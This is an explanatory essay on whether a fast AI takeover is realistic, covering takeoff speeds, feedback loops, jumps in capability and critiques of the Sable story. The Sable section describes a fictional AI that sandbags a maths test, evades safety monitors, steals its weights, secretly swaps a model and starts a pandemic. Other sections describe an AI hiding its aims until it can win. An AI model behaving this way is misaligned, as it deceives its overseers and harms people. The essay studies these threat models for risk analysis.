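# Whether a fast AI takeover is realistic, and how intermediate stages of capability change the risk

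## What a fast takeover is and which stages could come before it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not humans survive. People who study catastrophic risks from AI have argued for more than a decade about whether this could happen and how much warning the world would get. In a fast takeover, humans lose control within about a year of the first clearly dangerous systems appearing. The warning window is the time between the first AI that is visibly dangerous and the first that nobody could stop, and much of the argument about fast takeover is about how long that window would be.

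Takeover is a narrower idea than catastrophe. If an AI's attack killed much of humanity and also wrecked the data centres it ran on, it would cause a catastrophe without gaining control of anything. To take over, an AI would seem to need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems), explains the term on the blog Planned Obsolescence as the ability to impose one's will on everyone else. A country could also hold such an advantage, and Cotra gives the example of one whose six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. A takeover might also happen without a single dominant AI, if many systems collectively ended up with control that none of them could have seized alone.

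Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. It ends with superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. If humans kept control throughout, there would be a takeoff without a takeover, and an AI might also take over well before the takeoff ended. Bostrom classed takeoffs by length. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of that part of his book, lists the classes as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

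Later writers have used "slow" for much faster takeoffs. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took the gradual side in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, while the most advanced economies now grow at about 2 per cent. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

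### Quick progress, sudden jumps and sudden danger

Arguments for a fast takeover often conflate three claims: that progress is quick, that it is discontinuous, and that danger appears suddenly. Any of them can be true without the others.

A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes two ways one could happen around human-level AI. First, a design might work only once its last piece is in place. A computer emulation of a whole brain, for example, would presumably be of little use if it were only 99 per cent complete. Second, the world might already have far more computing hardware than the first human-level AI needs, so the AI's owners could immediately run it very fast or in very many copies.

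AI's record on software tasks shows that progress can be quick without a jump of this kind. METR estimates a "time horizon" for each AI system, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the system should succeed half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours a year after that, a 180-fold increase in two years. The trend did steepen, and METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days for models since 2023. But a doubling every four months or so is still a regular trend that anyone can project forward. If it holds, a system that manages one day's work this January will have a successor that manages eight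 days' work next January.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these numbers come from self-contained tasks with a clear test of success, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A twelve-hour horizon is closer to what a newly hired contractor could do in twelve hours than to what an experienced employee could. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On this kind of task, though, the growth has been smooth and very fast. Astral Codex Ten compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

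Danger can still appear suddenly when capabilities improve smoothly, because safety often depends on a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that people could stop any AI capable of week-long projects but not one capable of six-month projects. If the length of the projects AI can complete doubled every four months, AI would go from the first level to the second in a little over a year and a half, and each new model would look like an ordinary improvement on the last. An AI with hostile aims would also have a reason to do nothing alarming until it could win.

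People outside the AI companies might see even less. On the classic fast-takeoff view, as Cotra describes it on Planned Obsolescence, AI's thinking abilities improve rapidly while physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots hardly changes. Then a vastly superhuman AI produces centuries' worth of new technology in months, weeks or days. Anyone watching the physical world would see a sudden jump, even if the AI's abilities had grown without one.

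The best-known positions in the debate combine these claims differently. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Yudkowsky expects both a jump around human-level AI and a runaway feedback process, while Christiano expects the feedback without the jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months. Rejecting both the jump and the runaway feedback is therefore not enough reason to expect slow change.

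### Two feedback loops

Cotra's "slow" and "fast" camps both expect AI to speed up its own development. Where they part is over whether software is enough.

In the first of the two feedback loops, AI improves AI software. When an AI helps researchers find a better algorithm, the next AI is more capable on the same chips. It is then a better researcher and finds the next improvement sooner. If progress kept accelerating this way with little or no new hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

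This loop could run in months because every step takes place inside computers that already exist. A company can copy a trained model onto more machines almost immediately, whereas a human researcher takes decades to raise and educate. Cotra and Piper argued in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that these AIs could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

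A loop of this kind does not guarantee acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that most technologies feed back into their own improvement to some degree. They focus on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI can keep speeding up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show why this may not happen even when AI does all the research. Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, and the loop may run short of something it cannot produce, such as data or computing power for experiments.

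The paper also roughly estimates how close the loop is to sustaining itself. In its model, this happens if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. The paper puts the figure at about 9 per cent for the period since coding agents appeared, and rising. METR (2026), a short note on the paper by two of the same researchers, calls the calibration "very loose" and adds that it cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The estimate is therefore evidence against the view that a software explosion had already begun, but much weaker evidence about the next few years.

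In the second loop, AI and robots expand AI production, which here means everything physical that makes and runs AI, including mines, chip factories, data centres, power plants and robots. More chips and power allow more copies of AI to run, and those copies design and direct more construction, which robots carry out. AI as a whole could grow explosively through this loop because the number of copies would keep rising, even if no single system on fixed hardware became any cleverer.

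This stage requires physical construction. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. If demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that human engineers and workers run the whole expansion. Robots that build robots would shorten the later rounds of expansion, but only once many capable robots were already at work. Robots are also easier to make than chips, which need precision in nanometres rather than the micrometres required for a robot's most critical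 components.

Physical production would take time to expand even if it were fully automated. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. That is extraordinary by historical standards but still slow compared with software, which might pass through several generations in the same year.

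The two loops also speed each other up. New chips ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, and better software makes robots more useful. On the gradual view, AI progress becomes explosive only once the physical loop is also running, so takeoff would take years, and people would see physical signs of it before AI could do all of science by itself.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Each loop closes gradually as AI takes over more of the work from people. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring this shift in a given sector of the economy by asking how much output would fall if no human could do any work in it.

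Without human labour, farm output would fall by 100 per cent. Tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000. Taking away the machines and keeping the people would also be disastrous, and would probably cut yields by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because people and machines depend on each other. Machines can therefore be very valuable to a sector and still be unable to run it.

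Cotra uses *adequacy* for the first point at which removing all the humans from a sector would no longer stop it completely, because AI could keep it going alone, however badly. *Parity* comes when losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing all the humans. People may still be better at many important subtasks at that point, and removing them would still slow the sector. *Supremacy* comes when removing the humans would raise output. Chess has already reached this stage. A computer alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner, who can avoid losing to another computer only by deferring to the machine on every move.

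Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors likely to set the pace for the rest. This gives six stages.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | With no human researchers, AI still makes some progress towards better AI | With no human workers, machines still turn out some chips, power and robots |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing the human researchers | Losing the AI and robots would cut output more than losing the human workers |
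| Supremacy | Research would go faster without the humans | Output would rise without the humans |

Cotra expects research to pass its three stages before production does, because the resulting AIs could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Production is more contested than research. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent or may never arrive. By their definition, such AI and its machines could maintain and expand themselves if every human were gone.

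Research adequacy could easily pass unnoticed. The only direct test is to withdraw every human researcher and wait, and no company would do that when AI could barely cope. In 2026 Cotra guessed that AI agents left alone would get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks. But she could also imagine tens of thousands of them writing bad code for years and slowly advancing the field, and would not have been "totally shocked" to learn that the milestone had already passed. Published company figures do not settle the question. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted as of May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals. That share does not measure how much would be lost if those people left. A safety plan that takes effect only once adequacy is detected may therefore never be triggered.

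Cotra argues that by the last of the six stages, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to. Most fast-takeover scenarios place the takeover earlier, and they can be compared on four questions.

Fast takeover scenarios differ in where they start. One that begins with AI already past human parity in research can look very fast because it leaves out the slower years before that point. Scenarios also differ in what drives the gains after that (a single discovery, the software loop, a growing stock of chips and robots, or some mixture), in how long it takes to get from the first clearly dangerous system to one that nobody can stop, and in whether the AI needs automated production before it can take over. An AI that still relied on human miners, chip engineers and power-station crews would have to keep them working after it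 took control, or replace them very quickly. If it had to wait for automated production instead, people could see the factories being built.

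## The original scenario of a sudden jump in capability

I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, described an early version of a sudden jump in machine intelligence in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence might cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

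Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) turned this into the general argument for an intelligence explosion: a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

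Good's argument leaves open how long each new design would take. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the time could be very short, in an online debate with Robin Hanson later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.) In Yudkowsky's scenario, a project builds an AI that can improve its own program, slowly at first. The AI gets more computing power, perhaps by breaking into poorly defended machines on the internet, and works faster. Eventually it understands the theory of AI as well as human researchers do. From then on, each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and it soon becomes far more capable than humans.

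Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the design effort going into it ("optimisation power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Humans supply nearly all the effort at first. After a crossover point the AI supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the AI improves. Bostrom then described a takeover that might follow, in which the AI hides its aims while it prepares and acts openly only when human resistance no longer matters. In one of his examples, tiny factories that the AI has already spread around the world all start producing nerve gas or insect-sized robots at once.

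Yudkowsky gave a similar ending in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It persuades or pays someone to mix the proteins, which assemble themselves into a microscopic factory. The factory builds bacteria-sized machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky presented this as the least a superintelligence could do, since it might well find a better method.

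The molecular machines make this takeover so fast. With them, the AI would need no robots, chip factories or human workers. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but nobody has built general-purpose ones, and critics think that even a superintelligence would need a year or more of laboratory experiments to develop them. The scenario therefore depends on a second jump, in physical technology, right after the jump in intelligence.

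### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared self-improvement to investing in bonds. An investor who spends the interest on a bond earns the same amount every year, so total earnings follow y = mt, where m is the yearly return and t is time. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, growth is proportional to the amount already invested (dy/dt = my), so the total grows exponentially, as y = e^(mt). An AI that improves itself is like the investor who reinvests. Yudkowsky thought this loop would either fizzle out or grow explosively, because a gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

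He took a second comparison from nuclear physics. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite, layer by layer. The pile's behaviour depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so a single layer would make the difference between a reaction that levelled off and one that could run away. As Yudkowsky (2008) recounts in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the finished pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes.

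The comparison shows that a small change can decide whether growth continues, but the speed of that growth also depends on how long each round takes. At a k of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 rounds of fission. Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes because an average round lasted about a tenth of a second. If each round were a month of AI research, the same k would give one doubling in 96 years. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* raised a similar objection to the bond equation, which is that m can take any value, so the equation can't be used to tell fast growth from slow until somebody measures m.

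Bostrom's ratio has the same gap. Suppose the AI does all the design work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, and if it rises faster, growth slows. Yudkowsky accepted that feedback alone was not enough for explosive growth. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he noted that a loop can stall for "a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. He said this was why compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, do not improve explosively when they optimise themselves.

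Christiano's main reply, in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, was that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in a text conversation. Christiano expected that at some point AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason why this would happen only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or even an hour, before the great one.

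Each round of self-improvement takes longer with modern AI than in the 2008 scenario, where an AI rewrote its own source code. Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that a working AI's code would be small and already well optimised, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned connections. Language models turned out this way. Their abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to make a model much cleverer by editing them directly. A better model usually takes experiments and a new training run, which need time and a great many chips. The feedback argument still applies, but the loop now includes a whole company's research.

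### A missing ingredient and unused hardware

Yudkowsky also expected jumps that did not depend on feedback. *Hard Takeoff* suggests that general intelligence might work only once the last piece is in place. Jumps can also come from an insight that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did. Yudkowsky expected the biggest jump when an AI could do its own AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject.

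Hanson did not think a few insights would be enough. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can dominate most industries. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. He saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thought effective tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Competitors can also copy one another's ideas, and Hanson thought this was the main reason no single group had come to dominate farming or industry.

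Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because little of the team's output went back into improving its own abilities. In 2021 he added examples of inventions that had no predecessor nearly as good. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used mostly existing techniques and still broke the trend in computer Go. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano replied that jumps like AlphaGo's are easiest in areas where people have spent little. He expected that by the time AI mattered most, it would be an industry with trillions of dollars of accumulated research behind it and few easy gains left.

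Progress in language models has so far supported Christiano's view. He and Yudkowsky were talking shortly after OpenAI released Codex, an early AI for writing code. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, and he expected various jumps to follow. Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. METR's record of models completing steadily longer software tasks looks much more like Christiano's prediction.

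But smooth scaling does not weaken the argument that a hostile AI would wait until it could win. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious, but a slightly more capable AI that could hide everything might attack. The story that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025 relies on this argument.

Unused hardware could also produce a jump. An AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. If it then got 10,000 times as much computing power, but used it so inefficiently that it worked only ten times faster, it would still need only five years, and each improvement would benefit a far larger system.

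This argument is weaker for language models than it was for the AI of 2008. Developers already train their leading models on enormous clusters, so the next model will not have a vast store of idle hardware to run on. The surplus would return if somebody discovered an algorithm that needed far less computing power, because the algorithm could run on the chips companies had bought for language models.

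### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky used chimpanzees to make an argument from evolution, and Good's lizard and baby Newton were an early form of it. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have a similar overall anatomy. Yet humans build nuclear power stations, and chimpanzees have nothing even a tenth as effective. This suggests that a small change to a mind's design can make it enormously more capable.

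In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, not for producing technology. Their uselessness as engineers therefore shows little about how useful a slightly-less-than-human mind could be. AI developers, by contrast, aim for usefulness from the start. In a passage reproduced in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano adds that evolution cannot select for skills that will matter only to distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain much less from human intelligence than whole groups do.

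Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small set of changes opened up a huge range of new abilities at once, so such changes must exist. He allowed that gradient descent, the method that trains today's AI by adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time, might follow a smoother path. In 2008 he had called the comparison "only a light suggestion", since a few million years is long enough for many separate changes to build on one another.

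The human case is good evidence that such design changes exist, but poor evidence that AI developers will come across one suddenly. It can also support a fast takeoff without any jump. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, notes that chimpanzees might be unable to do even a fifth of human work, however well evolution had prepared them for it. If a brain three times as large accounts for the difference, AI that can do a fifth of the economy's tasks may need only a modest increase in scale to do them all. Developers could achieve that increase quickly through ordinary progress.

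### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for jumps in nearly forty historical trends. In 2020 it reported ten events that each advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the 1987 discovery of a material that superconducts at much higher temperatures. About a third of the trends contained at least one such event, but that share overstates how common these jumps are, because the group picked many of the trends in the hope of finding one. The strength of chess programs, one of the closest comparisons to AI, showed no jump worth even ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

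Large jumps are therefore uncommon, though not so rare that anyone can rule one out. Several came when people began doing an old job in a completely new way, as when nuclear fission replaced chemical explosives. Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule that a slightly worse version comes first. A large jump in AI would be more likely if the next important advance were something as different from a language model as fission is from dynamite, rather than a better language model.

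Christiano's test for a slow takeoff looks at the whole economy. World output must double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a borderline example, in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. If human work produces one unit, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from one unit to three, taking the total from two to four. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to one unit, which by itself nearly doubled the economy, and ordinary growth supplied the rest. The takeoff therefore just counts as slow, but it would not if AI output grew much faster than threefold a year.

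History is of little help in predicting the result. Using a scaled-up version of this test, AI Impacts found two possible precedents for a fast takeoff, both around the start of farming, but the output figures for that period are extremely rough.

Yudkowsky rejected economic output as a measure because he expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead". He thought regulation and institutional delay would keep early AI from having much effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval and distribution take months. Christiano conceded part of this, and thought a hard takeoff very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly began to.

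AI could now fail the test without any jump in its abilities. If superintelligence were only two or three years away, there would be no time for a four-year doubling of economic output first. The test is a better measure of how far AI has spread through the economy before takeoff than of whether progress was smooth. In Christiano's 2026 scenario, AI takes over from inside an AI company.

### Why a new algorithm could still bring a jump

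In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in detail for a sudden jump in capability. He thinks superintelligence will come from an algorithm closer to the human brain's, rather than from language models. Such an algorithm would keep learning from experience and could master new subjects without first imitating enormous amounts of human writing. Human brains already learn this way, so such an algorithm is possible, and Byrnes thinks its core is fairly simple.

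An unfinished version might be worse than language models at everything, so few people would pay attention to it. Byrnes guesses that once it did something impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and thirty person-years of more research, which a small team could do within months. He thinks a single chip might be enough to run the equivalent of one human mind, which would bring back the surplus of hardware that language models have used up. He does not think the AI would need molecular machines, because it could steal money, hack computers, manipulate people and release pandemics, then rebuild with salvaged chips and robots. Critics doubt that it could keep its power supply going for long enough.

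Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that a weaker and less efficient version would come first. Developers would probably combine it with language models and run it on very large clusters. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research, using far more hardware, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He also thinks that, around the level of the best humans, ten times as much computing power adds only about 1.2 standard deviations of ability. If that rate held throughout, going from 2 standard deviations above average (a skilled professional) to 7.5 (strongly superhuman) would take nearly 40,000 times as much. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires some bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, and he doubts this kind of algorithm has one.

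Greenblatt's objection fits the way AI has developed so far, since companies now try promising ideas at large scale very quickly. But the smooth progress of language models is weak evidence against Byrnes, whose prediction is about a different technology. If he is right, people could have very little warning, because the systems leading up to the jump would look unimpressive and the most closely watched trends would not include them.

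## The Sable story, in which steady progress ends in a sudden attack

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tell a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world before it becomes a superintelligence. In Yudkowsky's earlier scenarios, the AI began by redesigning itself to far exceed human ability. Sable cannot do this for its first three years, and for much of that time it needs people to keep its power stations and data centres running.

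Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, explains in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares chose this limit to show that their argument does not need an intelligence explosion. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they describe the story as "especially slow and comprehensible" compared with other plausible ones. The company could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence. They present only the ending, in which humanity loses, as a prediction.

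### From a mathematics test to a takeover

When the story begins, a company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable, unlike earlier AIs, has a humanlike long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on at once, and reasons with lists of numbers rather than words. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 AI chips to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when the book came out. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable does that night, even if each of Sable's thoughts were worth only one English word.

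Sable spends part of the night improving how it thinks. After an hour its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's safety monitors, which worked on earlier models, no longer detect plans to escape. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it solves only a few lesser problems to avoid attention. It also repeats certain thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen them in every future copy. Galvanic is pleased with the results and releases Sable to corporate customers a few days later.

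The copies inside those companies begin to coordinate. Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and runs a copy on 2,000 unmonitored chips. It still cannot make itself much cleverer, because more training might change its goals and it does not understand its own workings well enough to redesign them by hand. Instead, it spends the next five months extending its influence. Galvanic is about to release a smaller model to the public, and Sable secretly replaces it with one of its own design. It earns and steals money, recruits human helpers, looks for ways into laboratories and promotes research on robots. It also sabotages rival AI projects, although it cannot get to some military ones.

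Sable attacks because of the danger from rivals. It wants to weaken human control without losing the people who maintain its hardware, so it causes a pandemic of an illness that only its own treatments can cure, which lets it choose whom to save. Soon every AI chip in the world is running Sable to design cures. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population has died, and employers short of workers have stopped resisting automation. The illness later returns, and factories build humanoid robots to replace the people who die. For a while, a shrinking human workforce and a growing number of robots run the infrastructure together.

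Three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable finally understands its own mind. It rewrites itself, quickly becomes a superintelligence, and within about a week develops the kind of molecular machinery that Yudkowsky's older scenarios relied on. It no longer needs people, and humanity dies out.

Sable therefore attacks roughly half a year after its release, and superintelligence follows more than two years later. AI production has not reached adequacy when Sable attacks, so the plan works only if enough workers survive until the robots can replace them.

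### MacAskill's objection

In a review quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely". He accepts that progress might be very fast, and that AI able to automate AI research might lead to superintelligence within months or years. But he expects each model to be somewhat better than the last. He thinks the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, people could use vast amounts of AI labour to make the next generation safe, and would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems would be like.

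Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, made a similar criticism. She later withdrew her claim that the book depends on an intelligence explosion, but still thinks the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

The story does open with a jump in capability. Galvanic's engineers badly underestimate their model, and are impressed by a few modest theorems when it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis. A real company would probably build a poor version of Sable's parallel thinking first and measure how it improved with scale. Its competitors would probably have systems nearly as good, yet no other AI does anything important in the story.

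The world also reacts very little. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that Galvanic does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world that already has AI close to Sable's level. Better security might have stopped Sable from stealing its weights, and cheap language models could have checked its messages and memory for signs of plotting. Harms replies that people in the story do have time to notice the danger. He thinks developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, none alarming enough to make most developers change course.

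### How steady improvement can lead to sudden danger

Simon Lermen, who writes about AI safety, answered MacAskill with a version of the threshold argument. He argued that an AI that gained one IQ point a day would still go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them within a fairly short period.

Lermen gives several examples of steady progress leading to sudden change. In nine months of 2025, ordinary improvements to the same kind of model took coding agents from somewhat useful to able to automate much of software development. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for forty years, yet a grandmaster who could expect to beat a computer in 90 per cent of games in 2000 would have lost 90 per cent ten years later. Engines improved for two centuries before 90 per cent of America's horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The "sudden" changes in these examples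 took between nine months and twenty years. Lermen explains why danger might rise steeply near a threshold, but how long that rise takes depends on how fast the underlying skill improves.

The chess rating formula makes this easier to see. It gives a player's chance of winning as

chance = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's lead in rating points. (Strictly, it predicts the average score, with a draw counting as half a win.) Suppose a takeover plan has five independent steps, and at each one the AI has to beat the people trying to stop it. Its chance of completing the plan is then its chance at one step multiplied by itself five times.

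| AI's lead in rating points | Chance at one step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | 24% | 0.08% |
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| +200 | 76% | 25% |
| +400 | 91% | 62% |

If the AI's lead grew by 100 points every quarter, it would go from the top row to the bottom in a year and a half. Anyone following its rating would see six equal gains, while its chance of succeeding at each step nearly quadrupled and its chance of completing the plan rose almost 800-fold.

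The assumed pace makes a great difference. The same change would take twelve years at the 50 points a year that Lermen gives for chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that programs played as well as weak human players by 1957 but did not pass the highest human rating until 2006.

Defenders would also improve. The formula depends on the AI's lead over them, so if the AI gained 100 points a quarter and the defenders gained 60, the year and a half would become three years and nine months. People could make some of those gains by using AI themselves if that AI was on their side, but in the story the AI designing the cures is Sable, which is not.

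Failed attempts could give people a warning. An AI that tried its plan once a quarter, starting 200 points behind, would have about a 96 per cent chance of failing all of its first three attempts. A patient AI would wait longer before trying, but waiting is risky because its developers might replace it or a rival might act first. Fear of rivals is why Sable attacks when it does. If there were many AIs with hostile aims, some might overestimate their chances and reveal the problem. Harms accepts that people could learn something from a weaker AI's failed takeover, but says this would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

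The five steps are unlikely to be independent. If one general ability decided them all, an AI that could manage the first could probably manage the rest. In the extreme case, its chance of completing the plan would equal its chance at a single step. An AI 200 points behind would then have a 24 per cent chance, so the danger would begin earlier and rise less abruptly. But if one step did not depend on skill, and the AI had only a 10 per cent chance of passing it however clever it became, its chance of completing the plan could never exceed 10 per cent. People who noticed the first step could also make the later ones harder.

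Lermen expects the main dangerous abilities to arrive close together because they all depend on general intelligence. If one came much later, people would have time to study the others, but the others would be even stronger by the time it arrived.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks steady progress guarantees a gradual rise in danger, but a weaker answer to MacAskill's point about the period before the threshold, because people might use that time to make the next systems safer. But they would also have to check that the safety methods still worked on an AI that could take over, and a patient AI might behave well in every earlier test.

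### Evidence from ordinary work

A large study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI's ability to do people's jobs improves smoothly or in surges. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, while in a "rising tide" it gets somewhat better at a wide range of tasks at once.

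The researchers started with a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation and kept those where a language model might save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time. Their results cover 6,648 tasks, with one or two written examples of each. They gave the examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then scored the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without changes. The study collected more than 60,000 scores.

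Across all the models, 60 per cent of answers were usable as they stood, and 27 per cent were better than an average worker's. The best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. The paper projects 88 to 97 per cent success on most of these tasks by 2030 if that pace continues. It treats this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. However, its data include no models released in 2026.

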